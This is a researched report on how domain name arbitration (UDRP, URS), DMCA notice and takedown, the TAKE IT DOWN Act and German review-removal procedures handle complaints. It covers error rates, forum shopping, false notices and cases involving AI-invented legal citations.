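ICANN introduced the Uniform Rapid Suspension System (URS) in 2013 for the new domain endings that were about to join .com and .org. It has nearly the same three requirements as the UDRP but a higher standard of proof. UDRP panels ask whether the complainant's case is more likely than not true, as GigaLaw's *What is the Uniform Rapid Suspension System (URS)?* (2015) explains. A URS complainant needs clear and convincing evidence, and the examiner must reject the complaint if there is a genuine dispute about the facts. A complainant who is rejected can still try the UDRP or a court.

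ICANN's *Uniform Rapid Suspension System* (2026), a draft update of the procedure, sets short deadlines and word limits. The complainant has 500 words to make the case, and the company that runs the domain ending must lock the name within 24 hours of hearing from the arbitration centre. The holder then has 14 days to respond in up to 2,500 words, and a single examiner decides. The filing fee was $375 in 2014, according to CircleID's *ICANN's Uniform Rapid Suspension* (2014).

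The URS is also more lenient than the UDRP toward holders who miss the deadline. A holder who loses by default can respond up to six months later, or up to a year later if they ask for an extension in time. The website then comes back online while an examiner reviews the case afresh. A holder who loses a UDRP case by default has ten business days to start a lawsuit.

Complainants have shown little interest in the URS. An undated CircleID article counted about 1,200 URS cases in all, whereas the UDRP centres have listed more than 116,000. CircleID's *The URS Also Applies to These Top-Level Domains* (2017) attributes this to the standard of proof and the weak remedy. The winner gets only a suspension of the name until its registration runs out, with an option to add a year, and not ownership. Companies seem willing to pay several times as much to take the name away for good. The undated article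 also found that examiners had sometimes ordered suspensions without the required clear and convincing evidence, particularly for three-letter names.

### What 90,153 decisions show

The largest study of the UDRP, *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* by Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, appeared at a computer security conference in February 2026. It covers the decisions that the five centres published between December 1999 and August 2024. The decisions have no standard format, so the researchers labelled 229 of them by hand and trained a language model to find the dates, parties, lawyers, panelists and defaults in the rest. On 61 test decisions, the model scored 79 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong details. Its score was 95 for filing dates and 67 for complainants' addresses.

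The study covers the 90,153 decisions in English, which are about nine in ten of the decisions with readable text. It cannot cover about 17,000 disputes that have no published decision, mostly because the complainant withdrew or the parties settled. The domain holders in those disputes may include cybersquatters who gave up and holders who had a good case but did not want to fight.

For 2013 to 2020 the researchers put the complainants' win rate at about 92%, close to ICANN's own estimate of 93%. It varied greatly with the size of the panel and whether the respondent took part:

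| Panel | Complainants' win rate after a default | Complainants' win rate when the respondent took part |
|---|---|---|
| One panelist | Above 95% at most centres | Above 70%, except 63% at the Canadian centre |
| Three panelists | Above 70% at most centres | Below 50% |

Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a complainant without a lawyer spends $1,720 per dispute on average, and one with a lawyer $4,592. They applied today's fees to all the cases and assumed a flat legal fee of $3,000, the median price at six law firms, rather than using records of what people paid. A lawsuit is still far more expensive, since legal fees of around $100,000 are common in American federal court cases over domain names.

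The respondent's costs are less predictable. The researchers assume an average of $1,950 for a lawyer. Zak Muscovitch, a lawyer for the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain name investors, says that some responses take up to 40 hours to prepare. In *Panel*, a digest of recent decisions, Raheja quotes his explanation that a complainant can allege bad faith in one line, but the holder may need old receipts, company records and screenshots to refute it. Complaints have no time limit, so the holder can have 20 days to document something that happened many years ago.

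Most registrars and panelists met their deadlines, but the centres often did not. WIPO appointed only 11% of single panelists on time, and Forum appointed 51%. WIPO's late appointments were typically a week late for a single panelist and about two weeks late for a panel of three. In one 2026 case, WIPO appointed three panelists 54 days after the complaint was filed, and they still had to decide the case.

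A transfer order also takes time to have any effect. No rule sets how quickly a registrar must act once the ten business days are over, and the centres told the researchers that they do not track it. The researchers therefore looked for the day each domain name began to point to different servers. The median was 24 business days after the decision, or nearly five weeks. With the usual two months added, complainants wait about three months to get the name. That is not much less than the 128 days the Munich publishers needed, although arbitration costs far less.

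Harmful websites can stay up during this wait. At least one security scanner had flagged 5,678 of the names as malicious before the transfer order. Registrars transferred 2,966 of them within the median time and took up to four months to transfer the rest. The rest number about 2,700. Subtraction gives 2,712, but the study reports 2,751 in some places and 2,791 in another. The researchers did not check whether each site was still doing harm during the wait.

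### Clear cases, unanswered complaints or bias?

The complainants' win rate alone doesn't show how accurately panels decide. Suppose panels receive 1,000 complaints and accept 920, a win rate of 92%. If 920 complaints were justified, the panels may have made no mistakes. But if only 850 were justified, the panels could have accepted all of those and 70 of the 150 unjustified ones, so a domain holder with a good case would lose almost half the time.

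There is good evidence that many cases are clear. The UDRP was meant for the most flagrant cybersquatting, and most of the disputed names contain the complainant's whole trademark, often with another word added. The study found 446 respondents who had each faced at least ten disputes and who together accounted for about 14% of all cases. 279 of these respondents had lost every time. A company trying to recover dozens of imitations of its name from the same person should nearly always win.

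The effect of a default is harder to judge. A cybersquatter with no defence has no reason to write one, so complainants would win most of these cases even if the respondent replied. But a respondent may also default because the complaint went to an old address, or because a lawyer would cost more than the name is worth. The panel can't tell from the default alone which of these reasons applies.

Mulholland's case shows how much a panelist may have to take on trust. Limbury called the websites defamatory after reading only Mulholland's account of them. He may well have been right, but nobody argued the other side. Two months earlier, in Forum's *Lena Meadowcroft v. Tatiana Zagorovski*, the holder did respond. Meadowcroft said that the holder's website at lenameadowcroft.com, about a failed property deal, was defamatory. The holder argued that it was fair criticism, and that Meadowcroft had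 only applied for a trademark and had done so months after the holder registered the domain name. The panelist rejected the complaint because Meadowcroft had not shown that she did business under her own name, and he never considered whether the website was accurate or fair. Somebody like Holmen would probably fail at the same point, because most private people have no trademark in their names.

Complainants may win less often before three panelists because respondents with stronger cases choose larger panels, rather than because single panelists favour complainants. A three-member panel sits only if one side asks for it, and respondents who pay half of its fee usually believe they can win. The legal scholar Christie had proposed this explanation, and the researchers' data fit it. The researchers also found that respondents who take part do better before a panel of either size, which may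 again reflect the strength of their cases. Separating the effect of the panel from that of the case would require assigning cases to panels at random.

### Does the choice of centre favour complainants?

The complainant's right to choose the centre has been controversial from the start. Two early critics, Geist and Mueller, argued that it encouraged forum shopping, in which complainants file wherever they are most likely to win, and that a centre that often ruled for respondents would lose business. Donahey and others disputed this. According to a summary by Adjibi and colleagues, other researchers found that complainants did file more often with centres where complainants won more often, but the most recent studies of this kind were inconclusive. The centres' results now differ less than they did in the early years. In the third quarter of 2025, complainants won 94.0% of decisions at WIPO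 and 97.4% at the Czech Arbitration Court.

Adjibi and colleagues looked at the lawyers instead, because they file far more cases than most of their clients and know the centres better. About half of the cases with a lawyer came from firms that had used the same centre every time or all but once. Another 218 firms had permanently switched centres, 62 of them straight after a loss. The remaining firms kept alternating. For each of these, a statistical model predicted the choice of centre from the number of domain names, the parties' locations, the size of the panel, the usual length of a case and the firm's recent win rate at each centre. For 169 of 291 firms, the predicted probability of choosing a centre was higher when the firm's past win rate there was higher. Together with the 62 firms that had switched after a loss, these firms handled 26,977 cases, or 34% of those with a lawyer.

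This is weaker evidence than "a third of disputes" suggests. The figure includes every case from a suspected firm, even if the firm chose the centre for its speed or location. The average correlation was 0.35, so past win rates accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in the predictions. The model also used the win rate to make those predictions, so some correlation is unsurprising. The paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the centres' marketing, such as seminars for trademark lawyers. A firm that looks for a friendly centre may still have a justified complaint, so forum shopping does not show how many decisions were wrong.

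Even so, the arrangement is hard to defend. Each centre's income depends on complainants, and the respondent has no say in which centre handles the case. Adjibi and colleagues suggest assigning cases at random, which would remove the incentive to favour complainants and make it possible to compare the centres fairly. They also support Geist's suggestion that three panelists decide every case, which would add only about a week but cost more.

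Another concern is that many panelists are trademark lawyers. The researchers checked the busiest panelists at each centre for conflicts of interest. In nine disputes, the panelist's own firm went on to represent the company that had brought the case, on average three years later. This suggests that direct conflicts are rare, but it does not show whether a career in trademark law affects how a panelist decides borderline cases.

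### Why nobody knows the error rate

If a panel concludes that a complainant has used the UDRP in bad faith, usually called reverse domain name hijacking, it must say so. The study counted 596 such findings in 25 years, fewer than seven per 1,000 decisions. The most common reasons were a lack of evidence that the holder had registered the name in bad faith, and a trademark acquired long after the holder registered the name. In 169 cases the complainant had first tried to buy the name.

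Some attempts to take a domain name through arbitration are fraudulent. The Internet Commerce Association's *‘Outright Lies, False Identity, and False Evidence’ Employed in Reverse Hijacking Attempt* describes a complainant who posed as companies that were defunct or had never existed, and submitted a copy of the domain holder's own cancelled trademark certificate.

Abuse can be common even when panels make few findings of it. Panels have no guidelines on when to make a finding, and many panelists are reluctant to make one. Respondents gain little by asking for a finding, because they cannot recover their costs, and GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) notes that a finding has no express consequences for the complainant. Some holders give up their names after a threatening letter, before any panel is involved.

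More importantly, hijacking findings cannot measure wrongful transfers, because panels make them only when they recognize a complaint as dishonest. If a dishonest complaint succeeds, it is recorded as an ordinary win for a trademark owner. The figures also miss cases that an honest complainant won but should have lost.

Court cases are not a much better measure. A holder who loses has ten business days to find a lawyer and sue, and may face costs of $100,000 over a name worth a few thousand, so most mistakes about cheap names will never reach a judge. ICANN's rules also do not require anyone to publish how these lawsuits end. A different result in court does not necessarily mean that the panel misapplied the UDRP, because the court decides independently, under its own law and often with more evidence.

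Jagex, the British company behind the online game RuneScape, has filed a series of complaints over domain names that contain "scape". One panel found battlescape.io confusingly similar to its trademarks, and another found that battle-scape.com was not. Different facts about the holders can justify different results on bad faith, but similarity depends mostly on comparing the name with the trademark. These two names differ only in a hyphen and an ending, so at least one panel probably made a mistake.

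Jagex also lost a case over grinderscape.org, a fan site registered in 2009, and filed a second complaint with a different centre, WIPO. The new panel accepted that the earlier decision appeared to conflict with a settled principle about trademarks registered after the domain name (*Jagex Limited v. R.S.H Grinder, GSS*, 2026). It still refused to reopen the case, because the UDRP deliberately has no appeals. The panel feared that wealthy complainants could otherwise wear down a holder by filing repeatedly. Jagex can still go to court, as can a holder who loses, but only if they can afford it.

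### Pleadings with invented precedents

Jagex also wanted a new decision because, in the first case, the holder of grinderscape.org, who had no lawyer, had quoted a decision that does not exist and a made-up passage from WIPO's guide to the case law. The new panel thought an AI system had probably invented both, which the holder did not deny outright. The panel called the use of fictitious references "serious misconduct" but found that they had not affected the outcome, because the first panelist had decided on other grounds and the invented quotations described the law more or less correctly.

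Complainants have also cited false precedents. In a 2025 case over upscaleavenues.com, a complainant without a lawyer cited several decisions that did not exist and others that did not support the argument. Raheja quotes the panelist, Robert Badgley, who wrote that AI was the most charitable explanation for the citations but did not excuse them. He rejected the complaint and found reverse domain name hijacking, partly because of the false citations. The complainant had also signed an agreement in 2019 recognising the other side's rights to the trademark. In *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence*, Meuwissen describes another 2025 panel that could not tell whether false references came from an AI system, carelessness or an attempt to mislead, and considered each equally troubling.

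AI could also make the UDRP fairer. Meuwissen, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, expects it to help more respondents answer complaints, since a chatbot can explain the three requirements and draft a response for almost nothing. Respondents do badly when they default, so this could matter more than any reform of the panels. But a fluent draft does not supply missing evidence. One holder submitted two business plans, probably AI-written, to show that he intended to use the domain names for a real business. The panel was not persuaded, because there was no sign of spending, financing or technical work.

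AI also makes complaints easier to write, though the centre's fee still limits how many people file. The greater danger in the UDRP is a default. Muscovitch points out that when nobody answers a complaint, no opponent checks the citations, and the panelist has to catch any invented ones alone.

Parties have also begun to submit AI answers as evidence. In a 2025 case over the term "payshap", the complainant submitted ChatGPT's answer to a question about the term's history, together with the prompt and dated search results. The panel treated this as the kind of evidence it would expect from a complainant in that position. A false AI answer could therefore help a complainant take a domain name from a holder who never responds.

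## How often does notice and takedown remove the wrong material?

A disputed website stays online during a UDRP case, but under notice and takedown the host removes the material soon after a complaint, and the person who posted it can argue for its return afterwards. No outsider examines the dispute unless somebody goes to court. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, checked a sample of American copyright complaints by hand. About 4% targeted the wrong material, and 28% had features that raised doubts about their validity. The complaints were from 2013, and nearly all went to Google's search engine. The figures that companies publish today are a poor guide to wrongful removals because they mainly count the false complaints that the companies caught.

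### From notice to restoration

Congress created notice and takedown in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A website that hosts users' material, or a search engine that links to it, does not have to pay damages for other people's copyright infringement if it promptly removes the material or link after the copyright owner sends a notice. A host that ignores a notice risks losing this protection. The owner can send the notice by email, without a lawyer or a registered copyright.

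According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a takedown notice must identify the copied work and the offending material, say where the material is, and give the sender's signature and contact details. The sender must also state that the information is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorised. Only the statement that the sender may act for the copyright owner is made under penalty of perjury. A photographer who owns the copyright in a picture therefore does not commit perjury by wrongly claiming that a newspaper had no right to print it.

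The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", which the law does not define in hours, and tell the user who posted it. That user can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe the removal was a mistake. They must also give their name, address and telephone number, and consent to being sued in a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has filed a lawsuit by then. A mistaken removal therefore lasts at least two weeks, even if the user objects within an hour. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its commercials shortly before the election.

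Section 512(f) is supposed to deter false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright has to pay the resulting damages, costs and legal fees. It has worked at least once, against Diebold, a maker of voting machines that had used copyright notices to suppress embarrassing documents. But the person who lost the material has to prove that the sender knew the claim was false, and American courts have held that a sender who honestly believes a mistaken claim need not have investigated it fully. The court can award damages only for losses the victim proves, and few people can put a figure on what they lost when a blog post was offline for two weeks.

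### Why hosts remove first

A copyright owner who wins a lawsuit can collect up to $150,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss. If a host earns one dollar a year from a video, keeping it up after a complaint makes financial sense only if the chance of having to pay that sum is below 1 in 150,000. The user who posted the video is a much smaller threat to the host, since many hosts reserve the right in their terms of service not to restore anything.

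Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of notices. Most hosts said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, and four removed everything complainants asked them to. One host with a review board for borderline cases described each decision to leave material up as "betting the company".

Some hosts do resist. One large company said that as many as 15 people might examine a difficult notice. Another sometimes writes to the sender that the material looks lawful. This occasionally persuades the sender to withdraw the notice, but the host removes the material if the sender insists. The hosts that make this effort mostly run sites where people post their own work, and they fear losing users who feel badly treated.

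### Errors of matching and errors of law

Google passes many of the takedown requests it receives to Lumen, a public archive. Urban and colleagues randomly sampled 1,826 of the 108 million requests, each about a single link, that reached the archive between May and October 2013. They and a group of law students compared the work named in each sampled request with the material it targeted. Nearly all the requests came from automated systems, most of them run by agents for music, film and pornography companies.

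In 4.2% of the requests, the reported material did not match the copyrighted work at all. The British record industry's trade association, acting for the singer Usher, reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. An agent for HBO, looking for copies of the series *Girls*, reported an episode of *New Girl*. An agent for Microsoft reported page 397 of a website's search results, which listed television programmes with "home" in the title and no Microsoft software. If the sample is representative, about 4.5 million requests in those six months had this defect, with a margin of error from 2 to 7 million.

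These are matching errors, which anyone can spot by looking at both items. Legal errors are harder to recognise because the material does contain the complainant's work but may still be lawful. American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted works without permission, for example in criticism, news reporting and teaching. Software cannot decide whether a use is fair by comparing two files, because the answer depends on the purpose of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on its market.

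Urban and colleagues also examined 1,732 requests about Google's image search. A single person in Sweden sent 53% of them, so the table leaves those requests out.

| Reason for doubt | Web search | Image search, without the Swedish sender |
|---|---|---|
| Notice may not meet the legal requirements | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint may not concern copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
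| Sender may not own the copyright | Not given | 6.1% |
| Any reason for doubt | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Press reports took the 28.4% to mean that almost 30% of takedown requests were faulty. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that most of the notices went to Google. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, although Urban and colleagues reported that most hosts receive few notices and still have people read them. Google helped pay for the research through a gift to a Columbia University institute, but the researchers say the company had no influence on the work and did not see the results before publication.

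A more serious problem with the headlines is that a doubtful request does not necessarily lead to a wrongful removal. The largest group of doubtful requests failed to identify the work or the material properly, often because they pointed to a whole page of search results. Over two thirds of all the requests concerned file search and sharing sites, where much of the material was probably pirated, so a careless notice could still target an illegal copy. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that a request was valid if the page had already gone, and Google had withheld some of the notices it refused. The rate of wrongful removal could therefore be above or below the 4.2% figure for matching errors, and the sample cannot show which.

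The image search requests are a better guide to what a complaints system for AI answers might receive, because they came mainly from individuals and small businesses rather than professional agents. Hosts told the researchers that first-time and occasional senders were the most likely to misunderstand or abuse the procedure. Over half of the requests that raised a question of fair use were about pictures on news sites. Others came from people who wanted a photograph of themselves removed, though the copyright normally belongs to the photographer. The Swedish sender had no copyright claim and was trying to remove forum and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. In six months she filed more than 10,000 forms with Google, containing nearly a million requests. Her complaints may have been justified, but copyright law has no test for defamation or threats.

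### Complaints that researchers knew to be false

Several researchers have tested how readily hosts remove material by sending complaints they knew to be baseless. In 2004 Christian Ahlert and two colleagues put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859, on the servers of a British and an American company, then complained in the name of an invented foundation. The British company removed the text. The American company asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint.

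In the same year, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom placed an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli with ten hosts and complained about it from a free email account. Seven removed it, although Multatuli had died in 1887 and his copyright had long expired. In India in 2011, Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven companies, and six removed more than the law required.

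Together, the tests covered 19 companies in four countries, chosen by the researchers, and the most recent test is 15 years old, so the results do not give a rate for today's large platforms. They do suggest that a host with no reason to check will accept an obviously bad complaint. They also suggest that a formal requirement can help, since the American company's request for a sworn statement was enough to stop the test, though a real fraudster might have signed one.

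### Five billion links a year

The early tests took place when complaints were still rare. Google received only 734 from March 2002 until the summer of 2005, according to a review by CREATe, a British research centre on copyright. In 2025 copyright owners and their agents reported more than five billion web addresses to Google's search engine, about 10,000 a minute. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google removed about 54% of these addresses from its results, had already received the same report for 8%, and took no action on 3%. The remaining 35% were not in its search index. Google puts such addresses on a blocklist so that they never appear, so it suppresses pages it has not looked at.

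The agent that sent more than 3.2 billion of these reports concentrates on pirate libraries and has a good record. Other agents have mistakenly reported Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles and government websites. TorrentFreak finds that Google usually notices such mistakes if the site is well known, but a small blog may not get the same protection. Even if only one report in 1,000 were wrong, there would be about five million wrong reports a year.

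Outsiders cannot easily check how often takedowns remove the wrong material. Google's public report on takedown requests stopped updating in early May 2026. Van der Sar had to download a 16-gigabyte archive to find that complainants had reported 5.25 billion addresses between January and 28 November 2026 (*Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*). By November, 54% of the reported addresses were not in Google's index.

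### What YouTube's figures show

YouTube has two main routes for copyright complaints. One is a public web form that anyone can use. The other, Content ID, compares every uploaded video with recordings supplied by rights holders and automatically makes a claim when it finds a match. Only 7,626 approved rights holders had access to Content ID in 2025.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of web form requests to be probable false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools. Limiting access to removal tools therefore seems to reduce abuse, but similar limits would shut out the individuals who most need a way to complain about AI answers.

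Like the hijacking findings in domain name disputes, the 6% leaves out false claims that succeed. Samantha Shokin's case shows how a false claim can succeed. Five years ago she uploaded her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. In October 2026 Media Nov Records, a year-old company that publishes AI-generated videos and sells a tool for filing takedowns automatically, told YouTube that it owned the recording. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube took down the video, gave her channel a warning, known as a strike, and rejected both of her appeals. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, quotes the complaint "I can't get in touch with a human being". When his publication, 404 Media, emailed Media Nov, the company withdrew its claim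 within minutes. It explained that the video had earned no money and had no views, but the video had 125,000 views.

Shokin's appeals should have been enough to get her song back, but she got it back because a journalist took an interest, much as press coverage helped the Australian mayor Brian Hood. YouTube has not published how often its reviewers reject justified appeals, but its figures for the second half of 2023 suggest that it examines objections more strictly than complaints. It removed the video in 86% of requests made through its web form. When uploaders sent counter-notices, it passed on only 21% to the complainant and rejected 76%. Many of the rejected counter-notices had no merit, such as those from people who thought that naming the copyright owner gave them permission to copy. But YouTube says that it is in no position to decide who owns a work, and in practice its uncertainty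 favours the complainant.

When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the claimant has 30 days to respond, and YouTube releases the claim if they don't. In a domain name case, by contrast, an accused party who doesn't respond usually loses the name. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims in 2025, about 0.5% of the total, and won 67% of the disputes, which means rights holders withdrew or did not defend about 8.7 million claims.

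The 67% is not an error rate for Content ID, because uploaders are most likely to dispute the worst claims, and some rights holders let valid claims lapse. The small number of disputes also doesn't show that the other 99.5% of claims were correct. Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue instead of blocking the video in more than 90% of cases, and many uploaders may not have cared enough to dispute the claim. Disputes over 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or let the video be restored, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit. Rights holders may have decided that a lawsuit cost more than the video was worth, but the figure also suggests that they maintain many claims only while doing so is free.

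### Copyright notices as a way of hiding criticism

YouTube lists "reputation managers", who use copyright claims to remove videos they consider defamatory, among the common abusers of its web form. Other abusers pretend to be a celebrity or a large company, or try to get rid of a competitor's videos. YouTube also describes a company that wanted to remove a video criticising its business practices because the video contained excerpts from one of its commercials.

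A "backdater" pretends to have published the material first. This also works against written journalism. Someone who wants an article removed copies it to a new website, gives the copy an earlier date, and reports the original as infringing. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to follow this pattern, many against news reports about alleged crimes and other misconduct.

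The newspaper may not learn of the removal for some time, because Section 512 requires a host to tell the user about a removal but does not require a search engine to tell a page's owner that it has removed a link. The article stays on the newspaper's website, but readers who search for the person's name no longer find it. An AI system that relies on the same search results could also lose this accurate source, so a fraudulent copyright notice may change an AI answer about the person without anyone complaining to the AI provider.

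### Why few people object

Only one participant interviewed by Urban and colleagues reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many had received none. Counter-notices have become more common on YouTube, where uploaders objected to 9.9% of removals through the web form in 2025, or about 267,000.

The hosts did not think that users who stayed silent agreed with the removals. They said most users knew little about copyright, could not judge the risk of being sued, and were frightened by the notices. Several hosts were reluctant to encourage users to object, even to clearly invalid complaints, because a counter-notice could leave an individual facing a film studio's lawyers. A counter-notice must also include the user's address, which can be dangerous. One host had seen cases in which allegedly abusive former husbands complained about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where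 the women lived.

Users are more likely to contest notices when they have more to lose. Section 512 requires hosts to close the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances, and many do so after three strikes. One such host said that users typically ignored the first two notices and started sending counter-notices after the third. The first two may have been just as mistaken, but users did not think a dispute was worthwhile until they risked losing the whole account.

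Pirates outside the United States have less reason to fear a lawsuit. One rights holder sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two concerned the rights holder's own mistakes, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would not sue them in those countries. A procedure that relies on the threat of a lawsuit therefore deters honest users in the United States more than it deters pirates abroad.

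Notice and takedown may also deter people from posting lawful material because they fear a complaint, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney surveyed American internet users about how they would behave in various situations, including after receiving a legal notice about something they had posted. Many said they would be more careful about what they wrote or shared afterwards.

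Answers like these show that people find legal notices intimidating, but not how much speech is lost, since people often predict their own behaviour badly and answering a survey has no consequences for them. Some of the caution may also be what the law is meant to encourage, if the person had been uploading pirated films. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to track what people post before and after a mistaken notice and compare them with similar people who never received one. The hosts' accounts of frightened users are closer to evidence of real behaviour, but they describe only people who had already posted something, and the hosts have their own interest in criticising the law.

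### Forty-eight hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the newest American takedown law, requires any website, app or online service that provides a forum for users' content to let people report intimate images shared without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and any copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and keep the person informed of its progress. This would also have helped the people who complained to OpenAI.

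The law has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. A platform therefore risks $53,088 if it hesitates over a doubtful request and nothing if it complies. Before Congress passed the law, civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use it against lawful images, including news photographs, and that platforms would rely on automated filters to meet the deadline.

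The lack of a counter-notice is easier to defend for intimate images than it would be for copyright. Restoring an intimate image by mistake can do lasting harm, usually more than removing a lawful one by mistake. A reviewer can also see from the image whether it is intimate, though not whether the person agreed to its publication. But a reviewer can't tell whether somebody was convicted of fraud by reading a statement that they were, and 48 hours may not be enough to obtain the court record. The duty to remove copies also covers only identical ones, which software can detect, while an AI system can reword a false claim each time it repeats it.

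The TAKE IT DOWN Act's effect on lawful images will be hard to track because the complaint website the FTC has opened was not set up to collect reports of lawful images removed after false requests. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports that the FTC has sent warning letters and intends to enforce the law vigorously. The FTC (2026) describes the website as a place to report platforms that ignored a valid request or offer no way of making one.

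## What happens when the complaint is that a statement about the complainant is false?

A host can often settle a copyright complaint by comparing two files, but it cannot check that way whether a restaurant served spoiled fish. German courts, the UK Parliament and the EU's Court of Justice have each set a procedure for complaints that a statement is false, and they divide the work of proving it very differently. In Germany, a business can get a review taken down by stating that it has no record of the customer, and Google removed about 1.6 million reviews there in 2025. In England, an author can keep a statement online by giving the website their name and address. In the EU, anyone who asks Google to drop a link to an article because it is false has to supply evidence.

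### A customer who has to prove the meal

German law lets a company demand the removal of false factual statements and of opinions with no basis in fact, as Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* explains. A harsh opinion about a meal is normally lawful, but if the author never ate at the restaurant, the opinion has no factual basis and the business can have it removed without discussing the food.

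The procedure goes back to a 2011 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice about a blog that Google hosted. A host that receives a sufficiently specific complaint must pass it to the author and ask for a response. If the author doesn't respond within a reasonable time, the host must assume that the complaint is justified and delete the text. If the author gives reasons for disputing the complaint, the complainant must provide evidence. In 2016 the court applied these rules to a website for reviewing doctors, which had to ask the reviewer for a description of the treatment and any documents that might prove it. In 2022 the court held that a hotel only had to state that the reviewer had not been a guest, unless the hotel could easily identify the reviewer.

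The rule is less one-sided than it sounds because it puts the burden on the person who is more likely to have evidence. A hotel cannot prove that an anonymous stranger never stayed there, but a genuine guest may well have a receipt. The rule works well if the guest sees the request, still has the receipt and cares enough to answer.

Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany* acknowledges that most defamation requests Google receives use the argument that the reviewer was not a customer. Google tells reviewers that a removal does not mean the business has proved anything. It advises them to appeal with the date and time of the visit, details such as the interior design, the names of possible witnesses and, best of all, proof such as an invoice, an order confirmation or a photograph.

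Google also seems to act earlier than the court requires. The 2011 judgment has the host ask the author first and delete afterwards. Lead Stories' *Google Germany Has Low Threshold For Removing Defamatory Restaurant Reviews If Challenged* (2026), a fact-check, reproduces a message in which Google told a reviewer that a restaurant review was "removed for now" after a defamation complaint. The reviewer had written "It was fine" and given three points each for food and service and four for atmosphere. Lead Stories rejected the popular conclusion that three-star reviews are illegal in Germany. Google removed the review because of the complaint, without having to find anything defamatory in it.

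The reviewer then has a fairly short time to appeal, according to Krantz in *How a Google Maps update exposes altered business ratings in Germany*. Many never do, and Google permanently deletes their reviews. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, quotes a commenter who claimed to have moderated reviews for Google and said that reviews are much more likely to stay up if the reviewer replies. The comment was posted anonymously under a YouTube video and is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Google's own advice to reviewers.

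### Where the 1.6 million comes from

According to the best-known figures, which Krantz attributes to the Berlin Consumer Centre, Google removed about 1.6 million Maps reviews in Germany in 2025 because of defamation complaints, compared with 450 in the rest of the EU. Germany therefore had 99.97% of the total. PPC Land traces that percentage to the magazine Fast Company, which cited official European data. Those data probably come from the European Commission's transparency database, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report each removal and the reason for it.

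Fast Company published its article on 27 October 2025, so its percentage cannot cover the whole of that year. The consumer centre may have updated the calculation, or the same percentage may have attached itself to a different period. Either way, a report that Google has to publish under the same law supports the scale. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025 and the whole EU:

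| Google Maps, January to June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Legal complaints received | 935,387 |
| Of these, complaints of defamation | 930,825 |
| Removals and similar actions because the content was deemed illegal | 919,363 |
| Complaints processed without human involvement | 616,632 |

At that pace Google would take about 1.8 million such actions in a year. The report does not break down the complaints by country, and both sets of figures ultimately come from Google, so neither independently confirms the other. But in both, complaints are numerous and Google accepts nearly all of them. The exact acceptance rate is uncertain because one complaint can list several reviews. Google typically acted in less than a day.

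Defamation complaints on Maps more than quadrupled from the 215,379 counted in Google's *EU DSA Report* for September 2023 to February 2024 to the later figure. The courts had already set the low threshold by then, so the growth probably reflects more businesses learning about the form, or paying someone to fill it in. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Löschen von Online-Bewertungen*, Steffen Kroschwald, who directs a consumer research institute at Pforzheim University, speaks of a deletion industry of agencies and law firms.

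Google can stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly send manifestly unfounded ones, usually after a warning and for up to six months. It did this to 67 users across all its services in the first half of 2025. That is a small number compared with 930,825 complaints, but a complaint is hard to call manifestly unfounded when the complainant only has to state that a name is missing from its records. An honest hotel could say the same about a guest who reviewed it under a nickname.

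### How many of the removed reviews were genuine?

German businesses cannot plausibly attract over 3,500 times as many false reviews as those in the other 26 EU countries together. The gap in defamation removals must come mostly from German law and how Google applies it. This does not mean that most of the removals were wrongful. Businesses elsewhere may have to put up with many fake reviews that a German competitor could have had removed. Google may also remove a fake review in France under its own rules, which would not count as a defamation removal.

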